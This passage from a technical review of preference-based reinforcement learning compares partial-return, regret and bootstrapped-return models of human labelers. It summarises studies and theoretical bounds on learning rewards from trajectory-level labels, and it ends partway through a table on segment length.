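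AIVAT also relies on known probabilities, which are available for a deck of cards but not for a slippery floor. Pan and Schölkopf train a neural network to model the random part of each transition, so their estimate of luck depends on the model's accuracy.

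## How return-based labels differ from human judgments

Even a return unaffected by chance may not predict which segment a person would choose. In the drone and backflip studies described earlier, people disagreed with the reward function on nearly 40 percent of pairs. Some of these disagreements probably come from mistakes or differences in taste. Others may follow a pattern, because people consider what will happen after a segment ends, while the return counts only the rewards within it.

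### Rewards outside the segment

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a car that speeds towards a brick wall and a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Suppose the reward is 50 for finishing the trip, −50 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. The speeding car's partial return is 0, because the segment ends before the crash, and the other car's is −5. With β = 1, a simulated labeler picks the speeding car 99.3 percent of the time.

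Regret brings the crash back into the score. Let V_max(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. If every action has a certain outcome, then

regret = V_max(start) − [partial return + V_max(end)]

The first term is the best return achievable from the start of the segment. The bracket adds the reward collected during the segment to the best return achievable from its end. The speeding car started safely, with a trip worth 50 ahead of it, and ended facing a crash worth −50, so its regret is 50 − (0 − 50) = 100. The best the other car could do from its start was scrape the wall and finish the trip, for a total of 45. It did that, so its regret is 45 − (−5 + 50) = 0. Knox and colleagues put the difference between the two regrets into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the segment with lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

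This formula uses actual outcomes, so it suits only tasks without chance. The general version uses expected returns:

regret = Σ [V_max(sₜ) − Q_max(sₜ, aₜ)]

where Q_max is the Q-value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

Regret can also separate segments whose partial returns are equal. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but the steps towards it have a regret of 0 and the steps away have a regret of 4. Partial return also can't separate segments from the middle of a chess game, because they contain no reward.

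With certain outcomes, the two approaches differ only by the values of the starting and final states:

regret₂ − regret₁ = (return₁ − return₂) + [V_max(end₁) − V_max(end₂)] − [V_max(start₁) − V_max(start₂)]

If both segments start in the same state and end in states of equal value, the bracketed terms are zero and the two approaches give the same labels. Complete episodes with a common start always meet this condition because no reward remains after the end, which is one argument for comparing whole episodes. The labels can differ widely for segments cut from the middle of an episode, which are what simulated labelers usually compare.

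### The delivery study

To test which score better predicts people's answers, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. The episode ended when the van reached its destination, which earned $50, or hit a sheep, which cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares also had a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1.

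After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers. The researchers had taught participants the reward function, so they could compute each segment's partial return and regret and test both on held-out answers. They also tested a flexible rule with separate weights for the starting state's value, the partial return and the final state's value.

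| Rule | Loss per answer | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50/50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Partial return improved on guessing half as much as the flexible rule did, and regret improved on it about five-sixths as much. All the probabilities are low, partly because participants could answer "same". Each "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss, however good the rule is.

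With the fitted weight on partial return set to 1, the final state's value had a weight of 0.94 and the starting state's value had a weight of −0.53. Judging by regret would give weights of 1 and −1, and judging by partial return alone would give zero for both. Participants therefore counted the final state's value almost as much as the rewards they saw, but corrected for the starting state's value only about half as much as regret requires. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the change in state value still had a correlation of about 0.3 with people's choices.

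These results don't measure how often an ordinary computed label would be wrong. Knox and colleagues chose many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, because those pairs best distinguish the two. The participants who remained had also shown that they understood the game, which may not be true of every paid annotator.

The researchers then learned reward functions from the answers and trained a policy on each. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although those from the regret model nearly always had slightly higher returns.

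Some of the data in this comparison was collected specifically to help the partial return model. On the first 1,437 answers alone, that model produced policies worse than random moves, while the regret model's policies were always near-optimal. The partial return model probably failed because both segments in each of these pairs had the same number of moves before any ending, so their sums couldn't show whether an extra move costs or earns money. If the learned reward makes every move profitable, the van does best by never delivering anything. Knox and colleagues added pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other, and the problem went away. The early failure is therefore better evidence of the limits of sums over equal numbers of moves than of how people choose.

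### When a learner mistakes regret for reward

If people judge by regret, most preference-based methods assume the wrong model, yet many of them work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. If the labels come from regret, the numbers that a standard reward model learns for each step are not rewards but

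advantage = Q_max(s, a) − V_max(s)

The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. A learner might mistake these values for rewards and train a policy to maximise their sum. The highest possible sum from any state is 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action can reach it. The mistaken reward therefore has the same best policies as the true reward.

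The advantage can even be easier to learn from than the true reward. In the example where every step costs 1, the true reward is −1 whether the agent moves towards the goal or away from it. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, so the agent finds out immediately whether a move was good. Using the advantage as the reward is a form of potential shaping, with V_max as the number assigned to each state. In tests on 100 gridworlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true reward.

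Learned advantages contain errors, and comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine their zero point. If every advantage is 1.1 too high, a step away from the goal scores −0.9 and the step back scores 1.1. The agent then gains 0.2 each time it goes back and forth, so it never finishes. If the advantages are too low, the agent may end an episode it should have continued.

In 1,080 training runs on small gridworlds, Knox and colleagues compared policies trained on the advantages as if they were rewards with policies that chose the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, one could predict which approach did better from whether the agent could gain by going in a loop and whether the best policy would end the episode. They reduced the errors by extending segments past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps, which moved the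 best action's score closer to 0 in most states, but not all the way. Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every action's score doesn't change which one is highest. But this only makes sense if the labels reflect regret.

A program that followed the regret model exactly produced all the labels in these experiments. The experiments therefore show that the mistake can be harmless, but not that it explains the success of methods trained on human labels. Advantages also depend on the layout of the environment. If someone moves a wall, a step that used to lead towards the goal may now lead away from it, so the old advantages will be wrong even though the true reward of −1 per step is still correct.

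The researchers apply the same idea to chatbots trained on comparisons of single responses. The usual method trains the chatbot to maximise the score of its next response and ignores the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for future rewards.

### People with mistaken beliefs

A person judging by regret has to recognise optimal behaviour, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues list this ability among the regret model's assumptions. The assumption didn't fully hold even in their own study, because they designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was often hard to find.

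In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show how a person's false belief can lead a learner to a false conclusion about that person's goals. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a trajectory that goes left. A learner that knows the true map and assumes the person does too can explain this choice only by inferring that the person values something on the left.

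They propose a score called the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V_person(end)

V_person is the person's estimate of the rewards still to come, whether or not it is right. The learner fits the rewards and this estimate together, then trains the policy on the rewards alone. It can tell them apart because a reward counts at every step where it occurs, while the estimate counts only at the end of the segment. In the treasure example, the learner would attribute the choice to a high estimate for the left edge rather than to a reward there.

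Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned rewards match the person's goals under two main conditions. A reward function must be able to express those goals, and the person must rank segments by the futures they imagine following them. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two artificial people had the same goal, but one believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. They often chose differently, yet the method recovered the same reward function from both. Reducing the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1, took about 15,000 comparisons, roughly eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected. Comparing only segments that end in the same state sped up learning, because the person's estimate of what follows that state cancels out.

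The bootstrapped model is also a safer choice when nobody knows how people form their preferences. It can learn from people who judge by partial return, since the estimate can be zero everywhere, but a learner that assumes partial return may infer the wrong goals from people who look ahead. None of the three models is safe if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment.

Marklund and Van Roy support their model with proofs and simulations, not human answers. The delivery study gives some indirect evidence. Bootstrapped return gives the starting state no weight and regret gives it a weight of −1, so the fitted weight of −0.53 is about halfway between them. Knox and colleagues also tried a model that added the final state's value and ignored the starting state's. Its policies were no better than the regret model's, and sometimes worse. Both analyses used the true optimal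 values instead of people's own estimates, so they can't settle whether bootstrapped return or regret better describes human judgments.

### Teaching people to follow a model

Researchers can try to bring people's preferences closer to a given model instead of looking for a model that fits better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with versions of the delivery game. One experiment showed people each segment's partial return or regret while they compared segments, but did not tell them to use it. Another taught people to calculate one of the two scores and had them practice with feedback. A variant of the training experiment then asked for preferences in a different game, about a spaceship.

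The last intervention changed only the question. The control group saw, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgments by partial return, the researchers asked, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage judgments by regret, they asked, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Answers closer to the target? | Policies from the learned reward |
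|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | yes | better |
| Show the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | yes | better |
| Train | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | worse |
| Train | Regret | 10 / 10 | yes | better |
| Train, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | better |
| Train, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | no | better |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | yes, slightly | better |
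| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | not significantly | better |

Displaying the score requires a known reward function, so it isn't an option for most real tasks. Training and rewording are practical, but the evidence for them comes from groups of only 9 or 10 people. The statistical tests compare individual answers, and answers from the same person aren't independent, so the tests may overstate how certain the effects are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the policies from performance curves and did not test the differences between them for significance.

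Regret training probably failed to carry over to the spaceship game because it was tiring. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than people trained in partial return. Regret training also had less room to improve answers, since the untrained group's answers already fit regret quite well. They fit it better than the partial-return group's answers fit partial return, even after training. This supports the earlier finding that people lean towards regret, although many of the same researchers ran both studies.

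Training people in partial return made them behave more like a return-based simulated labeler, but it led to worse policies in the original game. The researchers attributed this to known weaknesses of partial return, such as that it cannot determine the reward's zero point. Human answers that closely match computed labels are therefore not necessarily useful.

In a further experiment with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the question about decision-making had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider a segment's outcome and the position it ended in. It moved their answers significantly towards regret, which was not the intention. Small changes in wording can evidently affect the labels in ways that are hard to predict.

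### Human labels on 100-step clips

The delivery study used segments of only three moves. A typical move costs a dollar or two and the destination is worth $50, so the van's position can easily matter more than the rewards in the segment. In segments of 50 or 500 steps, the sum of rewards may matter much more.

*Preference Transformer* compares human and return-based labels for longer segments. The researchers themselves labeled pairs of 100-step clips, each about three seconds long, and a program labeled the same pairs by always choosing the larger partial return. The two disagreed on many pairs. In one, the program chose a clip in which an ant-shaped robot had come closer to its goal but had flipped onto its back, while the person chose the other clip. This resembles the car example, since a robot on its back will have trouble collecting any further reward.

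The disagreement may have other causes besides looking ahead. The labelers were told to mark down a fallen ant even if it was closer to the goal, so they were partly applying a different standard. In the robot-arm tasks, the reward comes only with success, so many pairs of clips may have had equal sums, and the program could not declare a tie.

The table shows how well policies performed with three kinds of reward model trained on each set of labels. The first scores each step separately, the second takes earlier steps into account, and the third, Preference Transformer, can also give some steps more weight than others. The robot-arm scores are success rates, and the others are on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

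| Tasks | Labels | Separate steps | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Ant in a maze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

On the hopping and walking tasks, the model with memory performed best with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer performed best with human labels. On the robot-arm tasks, the kind of label made little difference.

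The results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one hopping dataset, the model that scores steps separately fell from 63 with scripted labels to 12 with human ones. Preference Transformer fell from 45 to 20 in one large maze but rose from 23 to 42 in another. Scores also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations above 30 points on some hopping tasks, so part of these changes may be due to chance. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* leaves out the maze tasks because of a serious bug in the simulator's code, so the maze scores deserve extra caution.

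That paper's comparison suggests that the effect of the labels also depends on how the policy learns from them. The method that did much worse with scripted labels combined Preference Transformer's reward model with a reinforcement learning algorithm called CQL. When IQL replaced CQL, the policies did about equally well with either kind of label, as did those trained with the paper's new method, which has no reward model. A difference in final scores therefore doesn't measure how much two sets of labels disagree.

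Neither paper tests whether regret or partial return better predicts people's choices between 100-step clips. *Preference Transformer* suggests combining its approach with regret in later research. In principle, the two scores should agree more often on longer segments if differences in reward build up steadily. Suppose our two walking robots start in the same state and policy A's robot falls on the last step, which lowers its future reward by 5 points relative to B's. Over 50 steps, A has collected 2.5 more than B, so with β = 1, a labeler that uses partial return picks A 92 percent of the time, while one that uses regret picks B 92 percent of the time. Over 500 steps, A's lead grows to 25, far more than the 5 points lost in the fall, and both labelers almost always pick A.

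People might not follow either rule over 500 steps, which take about 15 seconds to watch at the speed of the clips in *Preference Transformer*. A viewer may not notice a lead of 0.05 per step, but will probably remember that A's robot fell over at the end.

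## What one label reveals about hundreds of steps

A preference label doesn't record the step at which a robot fell, even if a viewer remembers it. Training a reward model on a pair of 500-step trajectories means adjusting the rewards of 1,000 steps based on a single label.

### Every step gets the same push

Let p be the probability that the reward model currently gives to the label. The loss is −log p, and p depends only on the two sums of learned rewards. Each reward counts once in its sum, so raising any of them by a small amount has the same effect:

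change in loss per unit of reward = −β(1 − p) for each step of the winner, +β(1 − p) for each step of the loser

Training to lower the loss pushes up every reward in the preferred trajectory with strength β(1 − p) and pushes down every reward in the other trajectory equally hard. If a step occurs equally often in both, the pushes cancel. A neural network also changes the rewards of similar steps, but the label still gives every step in a trajectory the same signal.

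Suppose two robots walk equally well for 500 steps, except that one loses 5 points for a misstep at step 200. No step occurs twice. With β = 1 and all learned rewards starting at zero, p is 0.5, so training pushes each of the winner's steps up by 0.5 and each of the loser's down by 0.5. When the learned gap between their returns reaches the true 5 points, each step of the winner has a reward of 0.005 and each step of the loser has −0.005. The misstep accounts for only 0.2 percent of the loser's total. The label now has a predicted probability of 99.3 percent, which shrinks the push to 0.007. Training on this pair has almost stopped, although the misstep's reward is still wrong by nearly 5 points.

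### How many pairs it takes to find the mistake

Other pairs can correct this, because the misstep repeatedly appears in losing trajectories while harmless steps appear in both winning and losing ones. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of harmless step and each trajectory contains a random half of them. In every pair, one trajectory also contains the misstep and loses. In the first training update, N such pairs lower the misstep's reward by a total of 0.5·N. Their effects on each harmless step's reward mostly cancel, leaving a random error of about 0.35·√N.

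After 100 pairs, the total push is 50 for the misstep and typically 3.5 for a harmless step, so the misstep stands out. But two new trajectories differ in about 500 kinds of harmless step, whose errors combine to about 79, and the model would still often rank the trajectories by these errors rather than by the misstep. The misstep's push matches the combined error after about 250 pairs and is twice as large after 1,000. In this example, the number of pairs needed to match the error is half the number of steps that differ, so it grows in proportion to trajectory length. Later updates can improve on this, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

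More pairs don't help if two steps always occur together. If a robot gets up after every fall, a reward model can fit the labels equally well by penalising either falling or getting up. A robot trained with a penalty for getting up might learn to stay on the ground.

Equal pushes can also raise the reward for a bad gamble. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a risky action leads to a good state 10 percent of the time and a bad state otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The four labeled pairs in the example happen to contain three lucky gambles and two unlucky ones. In the pairs that compare the two actions, the risky action is preferred twice and the safe action once, so the net push raises the reward for the risky action and lowers it for the safe one.

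In all 500 training runs, a reward model that adds up separate step rewards predicted the four labels correctly, but in almost half the runs it gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action. Gao and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may still find the right policy, because the model also learns separate rewards for the good and bad states.

### Treating one label as 500 labels

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) assumes much more about the individual steps. It fine-tunes diffusion policies without a reward model. These policies are robot controllers that produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Vatsa, Xie and Jin consider it too laborious for people to compare single actions, so they use labels on whole trajectories and assume that each step of the winner is probably better than the matching step of the loser. One label on two 500-step trajectories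 then becomes 500 comparisons.

A higher return guarantees only that the winner earned more than the loser at at least one matching step. If the winner earns 0.05 less at 499 steps but the loser crashes at the remaining step and loses 50 points, the assumption that the winner did better at every step is wrong at 499 of the 500 steps. In the example with the misstep, the same assumption counts 499 ties as wins. For our two walking robots with independent noise at every step, the winner of a 500-step comparison has the higher reward at only about 52 percent of matching steps.

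The assumption also affects when training on a pair stops. In a summed model, all steps share one factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label. This factor shrinks once the winning trajectory's total is far enough ahead. In the step-by-step version, each comparison has its own factor. When each winning step is ahead by 0.01, the summed model has almost finished learning from the pair, but the gradient from each step comparison is still at 99.5 percent of its initial strength. Training therefore keeps lowering the scores of harmless steps in the losing trajectory.

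The matching steps also usually start from different states. Vatsa and colleagues derive their formula for two actions in the same state, where the value of the state cancels out. By step 300, one robot may be upright and the other on its back, and then the values of their states no longer cancel.

The method still worked well in their experiments, where they chose the winners by behaviour rather than return. In one task, a robot arm was meant to pass obstacles on the left. The share of runs that did so rose from 20 to 88 percent, and still reached 84 percent when 30 percent of the labels were reversed. A preference for passing on the left affects many steps, so the assumption is more plausible there than for a return that depends on one crash. Their loss also tolerates a chosen share of failed comparisons. They set this share to 45 percent on three of the five tasks, even without reversed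 labels, so many steps could fail to fit the assumption.

### When the labels hide a constant

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step changes the gap between two trajectories of lengths L₁ and L₂ as follows:

new gap = old gap + c·(L₁ − L₂)

If the segments being compared are equally long, c has no effect on the labels, however many the learner collects. This is harmless if the agent can't influence how long an episode lasts, since c then adds the same amount to every return. If the agent can influence the length, c can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues return to the task where every step has a reward of -1. Setting c = 2 changes that reward to 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, yet equal-length segments get the same labels under both rewards.

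They address this by including segments in which the episode ends early and fixing the reward after the end at zero. If one three-step segment ends after its first step and the other doesn't end, the constant changes the first segment's total reward by c and the second's by 3c. The gap between them changes by 2c, so the labels contain information about the constant.

Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids. Without early-ending segments, the summed-reward model led to worse policies, but the regret model did not. In the delivery study, removing only the early-ending pairs from the human data reproduced the summed-reward model's earlier failure. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1, the summed-reward model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999.

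Other researchers deal with the constant in different ways, often without discussing what they assume about the task:

| Fix | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Set the reward after the end to zero | Time after the episode has no value to the labeler |
| Make all episodes equally long | The agent should not gain or lose by finishing early |
| Shift the average learned reward to zero | An average step is neither worth prolonging nor worth avoiding |
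| Replace negative rewards with zero | Continuing an episode never does harm |

The first assumption holds for a program that adds nothing after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues point out that it may fail for people if finishing one task frees the robot to start another. Setting the average reward to zero is risky in a race to a goal, where every step should have a negative reward. Some steps then have positive rewards, and the agent may gain by repeating them.

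Gao and colleagues replaced negative rewards with zero on the hopping and walking tasks. They suspected that negative rewards led the agent to take dangerous actions that ended the episode, and performance was much worse on some tasks without this change. They acknowledge that the fix may not match the true reward. In *Preference Transformer*, separate step rewards learned from human labels scored only 12 on one hopping dataset, while Gao and colleagues' version scored 64 on the same dataset. The two versions differ in other details, but the low score may be due as much to the reward's zero point as to the human labels.

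Even when some segments include an early ending, labels from a noiseless labeler may not be enough to show which behavior is best. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can quit at once for −51 points or walk 51 steps to an exit. If the agent loses 0.5 points per step, the walk totals −25.5 and the agent should walk. If it loses 1.01 points per step, the walk totals −51.51 and the agent should quit. A labeler that always prefers the larger sum gives identical labels in both cases when the segments are 50 steps long, one step too short to include the whole walk, because 50 steps lose at most 50.5 points, which is still better than quitting.

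### When one episode is much longer

When whole episodes differ in length, comparing their returns depends on c, which can outweigh everything else. Many simulated walking tasks include a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. With a bonus of 1, a 500-step episode gets 450 more bonus points than a 50-step episode. A robot that stands still for 500 steps collects 500 points, so one that falls after 50 steps would need to average more than 9 points per step on top of the bonus to beat it.

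The label ranks the two returns correctly, but it gives little information about walking. Training on this pair pushes up the learned reward for each of the 500 steps in the longer episode and pushes down the reward for each of the 50 steps in the shorter one. A constant added to every reward therefore gets a net upward push 450 times as strong as the push on any single step. If the reward model gives every step 0.01, whatever the robot does, it already predicts a gap of 4.5 between the returns and assigns the label a probability of 98.9 percent. After that, the pair has almost no influence on the rewards for speed or balance.

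When each step is penalised, the same effect favours short episodes. The model can then fit most labels by giving every step a small negative reward. That reward is correct if speed is the only goal, but it doesn't capture other differences between the routes, such as minor collisions.

### What theory says about a single total

Theorists have studied how much a learner loses when it sees only one result for each trajectory. In the simplest case, the result is the return itself, possibly with noise. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a fixed dataset of n trajectories with H steps each and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Each trajectory has a score that equals its return on average. Their algorithm produces a policy whose expected return falls short of the best by roughly

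H²·√(C/n)

C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state at a given step and how often that combination appears in the data. Reaching a shortfall of ε takes about H⁴·C/ε² trajectories, and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can in general improve on how this number grows with H and ε. The known lower limit for data with a reward at every step is H³/ε², so they conclude that seeing only the total reward multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H.

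If we allow the same shortfall per step, going from 50 to 500 steps multiplies the number of trajectories by 100 under the first formula and by 10 under the second. The result assumes that the learner's candidate reward functions include the true one and that its candidate value functions can represent the algorithm's updates.

The proof of the lower bound uses a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty can't come from exploration or from learning how the environment works. If the learner saw a noisy reward at every step of this chain, it could estimate each action's average reward to within about 1/√n. The total shortfall would then be about H/√n instead of H²/√n, so step-level feedback is provably better here.

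The number of trajectories needed depends on noise in the scores. If a program recorded exact returns, H + 1 suitably varied trajectories would be enough to work out the better action at every step of the chain by solving linear equations. Converting these returns into preference labels loses that precision.

Ren and Xie extend their guarantee to Bradley–Terry labels on pairs of trajectories. The factor of H² remains, but the bound also includes constants that depend on the preference model over the whole range of returns. These constants can reintroduce the exponential growth caused by saturation. A constant shift is not a problem in their setting because all episodes have the same length.

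Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that explores and collects its own data. Their algorithm needs about C·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d reflects the complexity of the candidate functions and C measures how widely the policies differ in the states and actions they visit. This is at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs when it sees every reward. They make similar assumptions about the candidate functions and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If each step could earn up to 1 instead, the same bound would grow with H⁵, so its exponent isn't directly comparable with Ren and Xie's.

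To create the variety needed for credit assignment, the algorithm follows its current policy for the first h steps, then switches to a fixed reference policy, and repeats this for every h from 1 to H. Comparing the results for neighbouring values of h shows what one more step of the current policy is worth on average. The algorithm also fits the rewards and the value function jointly. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that fits a reward model first and explores afterwards can get stuck and never collect the data it needs.

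They prove the same rate for preference labels, leaving out constants that depend on β. These constants can matter a great deal for long trajectories, because rescaling returns of up to 500 to the range from 0 to 1 turns β = 1 into β = 500, and the slope of the logistic curve shrinks exponentially as β grows.

### Where totals fail

Seeing only totals can increase the number of episodes a learner needs by much more than a modest power of H. Chen and colleagues construct problems with just two steps and known transitions, where the reward depends on d features. A learner that sees the reward at each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, while any learner that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. The difficulty therefore depends on the form of the reward function as well as the length of the trajectory.

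Ren and Xie find another exponential gap when a trajectory succeeds only if every step does. Suppose each of 50 steps has one right and one wrong action. A random trajectory succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, and every failure looks the same to a learner that sees only overall success. If the learner could see which steps succeeded, one trajectory would reveal the right action at every step. They prove that without this information, any learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps. Preference labels don't help in this example, since nearly every pair is a tie between two failures.

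### Labels on single steps

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, researchers train a transformer on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one using examples of that task in its input, without further training. In the version with step labels, the examples give two possible actions in each state and a label for which is better. In the version with trajectory labels, they consist of two complete trajectories and one label.

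The researchers argue that step labels contain more information, make credit assignment easier and often reduce the number of trajectories needed. They report that models trained only on preferences did about as well on new tasks as models trained with rewards, across simple choice problems, navigation and robot control. But the same number of trajectories yields far more step labels than preference labels. With 500-step episodes, there are 500 step labels where a trajectory pair provides one preference label.

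Whether those answers are more useful depends on how the reward is spread over the steps. If a misstep costs 5 points, a Bradley–Terry labeler with β = 1 identifies it correctly 99.3 percent of the time, and the label applies to that step alone. If A leads B by 0.05 at every step, a step label favours A only 51.2 percent of the time. By the measure of information used earlier, 500 step labels then provide 125 units about the size of the lead. A single label on all 500 steps provides 0.0000035 units, while ten labels on 50-step segments provide 1,750, far more than either.

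Step labels also need to be based on the right quantity. A program that compares immediate rewards will prefer a step that earns 1 now even if it causes a fall later. Knox and colleagues point out that the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, doesn't affect the reward of a single step, so it can't be inferred from labels based on those rewards. To include later consequences, the program has to compare Q-values or advantages, which are harder to obtain.

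### Giving some steps more weight

If researchers have only trajectory labels, they can still use a reward model that treats the steps unequally. *Preference Transformer* gives each step a reward based on everything that has happened so far, and a weight based on the whole segment. It predicts the label from the difference between the two weighted sums:

score = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w_H·r_H

The weights come from attention, a mechanism that measures how relevant each step is to every other step. They are positive and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. The push on each reward is now proportional to its weight. If the misstep in our 500-step example had a weight of 0.5 and the other steps shared the rest equally, the misstep's reward would get 499 times the push of a harmless step's reward.

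But the model has to learn the weights from the same labels, and a single label doesn't show which steps should get a large weight, so pairs with varied steps are still necessary. In two illustrated maze segments, the weight rose sharply where an ant-shaped robot turned towards the goal and where it flipped over, so the model can pick out important events at least sometimes.

The weighted average also doesn't determine the reward's zero point, because adding c to every reward raises each score by exactly c, even if the trajectories have different lengths. Another weakness is that reinforcement learning uses the rewards without the weights. Suppose two steps both have a reward of −10, one with a weight of 0.5 and the other with a weight of 0.001. The second step changes the predicted score by only 0.01, so the labels provide little evidence of whether its reward is right, but it penalizes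 the agent as much as the first.

When labels come from summed rewards, every step counts equally, so unequal weights can't describe the labeler better than equal ones. *Preference Transformer* still had a much higher average than separate step rewards on the maze tasks with such labels, as the earlier table showed. Almost all of this gain came from two datasets with random starts and goals, where the scores rose from 4 to 68 and from 16 to 45. On the other two, the models scored within about two points of each other. On one hopping dataset, *Preference Transformer* scored 39 against 80 for separate step rewards. The researchers suggest that access to earlier steps helps the model produce more useful rewards, which would explain a gain without unequal weights.

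Gao and colleagues' method, Hindsight Preference Learning, uses future steps instead. During reward learning, an action's reward also depends on the next few steps, usually five, which a second neural network compresses into a short code. To get an ordinary reward for reinforcement learning, the method samples 20 likely futures for that action and averages the results. It learns which futures are likely from a large set of unlabeled trajectories. In the gamble above, if the action's reward is 1 when it leads to the good state and −1 when it leads to the bad one, the average is −0.8. The method consistently gave the safe action the higher reward.

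They also tested the method on four robot-arm tasks with 500 return-based labels each. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, the average success rates were 64 percent for Hindsight Preference Learning, 55 percent for separate step rewards and 35 percent for *Preference Transformer*. The new method scored higher than separate step rewards on three tasks but lower on button pressing, at 69 percent compared with 78. Each result is an average of five training runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

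Averaging several ordinary reward models didn't close the gap in a separate test, so the benefit probably comes from the information about likely futures. That information covers only a short stretch. Performance generally improved as the researchers extended that stretch, but became erratic or declined beyond a certain point, perhaps because longer futures are harder to compress. The information still wouldn't cover consequences that appear 100 steps after a mistake.

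## Segments of 50 steps or episodes of 500

A label on a 500-step episode covers both a mistake and its consequences, but the label may be nearly certain in advance, and it doesn't show which step mattered. Labeling 50-step segments reduces both problems but can miss the consequences. Several researchers have varied the length of the comparison, and their results seem to conflict because their experiments held different things constant.

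### Adding the future to a short segment

Assmus, Zhang and Ying designed SP3O to learn from short segments without a reward model. To keep later consequences in view, its labeler scores a segment of L steps as

score = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(L−2)·r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1)·Q̂

where Q̂ is the labeler's estimate of the discounted reward from the last step onwards if the current policy carries on. The gap between two scores then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The score resembles Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return.

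This rule is easier for a judge to apply than segment regret, because the judge only has to predict what the policy on the screen will do next, and watching it gives some idea of that. Assmus and colleagues assume that the judge's estimate is wrong by at most some amount ν.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and cut them into segments of L steps.
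2. Draw random pairs of segments, which may start in different states, and collect 50 votes on each pair.
3. Invert the vote shares to estimate the gaps in score.
4. Make the actions in the better segment more probable and those in the worse one less probable, in proportion to the gap.

If the labeler estimates the future exactly, this update has the same direction that whole episodes would give on average. Assmus and colleagues prove this for the first update after new episodes are collected, when the policy is still the one that produced them.

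### A bound with two competing terms

To study the choice of L, Assmus and colleagues suppose that the judge can watch N steps per update and bound the error in the estimated value of the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ √(L·ln(2/δ)/N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1)·ν

The first term grows with L because there are fewer segments when each is longer, and an average over fewer segments is less reliable. The second term comes from the judge's mistakes in guessing the future. It shrinks with L because the judge is then guessing about a more distant future, which discounting makes less important.

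As an example, we use γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and N = 90,000, the number of steps in 45 pairs of 1,000-step episodes. The discounted future return is at most 100 points, and we assume the judge can be wrong by up to 20.

| Segment length | Error from having few segments | Error from misjudging the future | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
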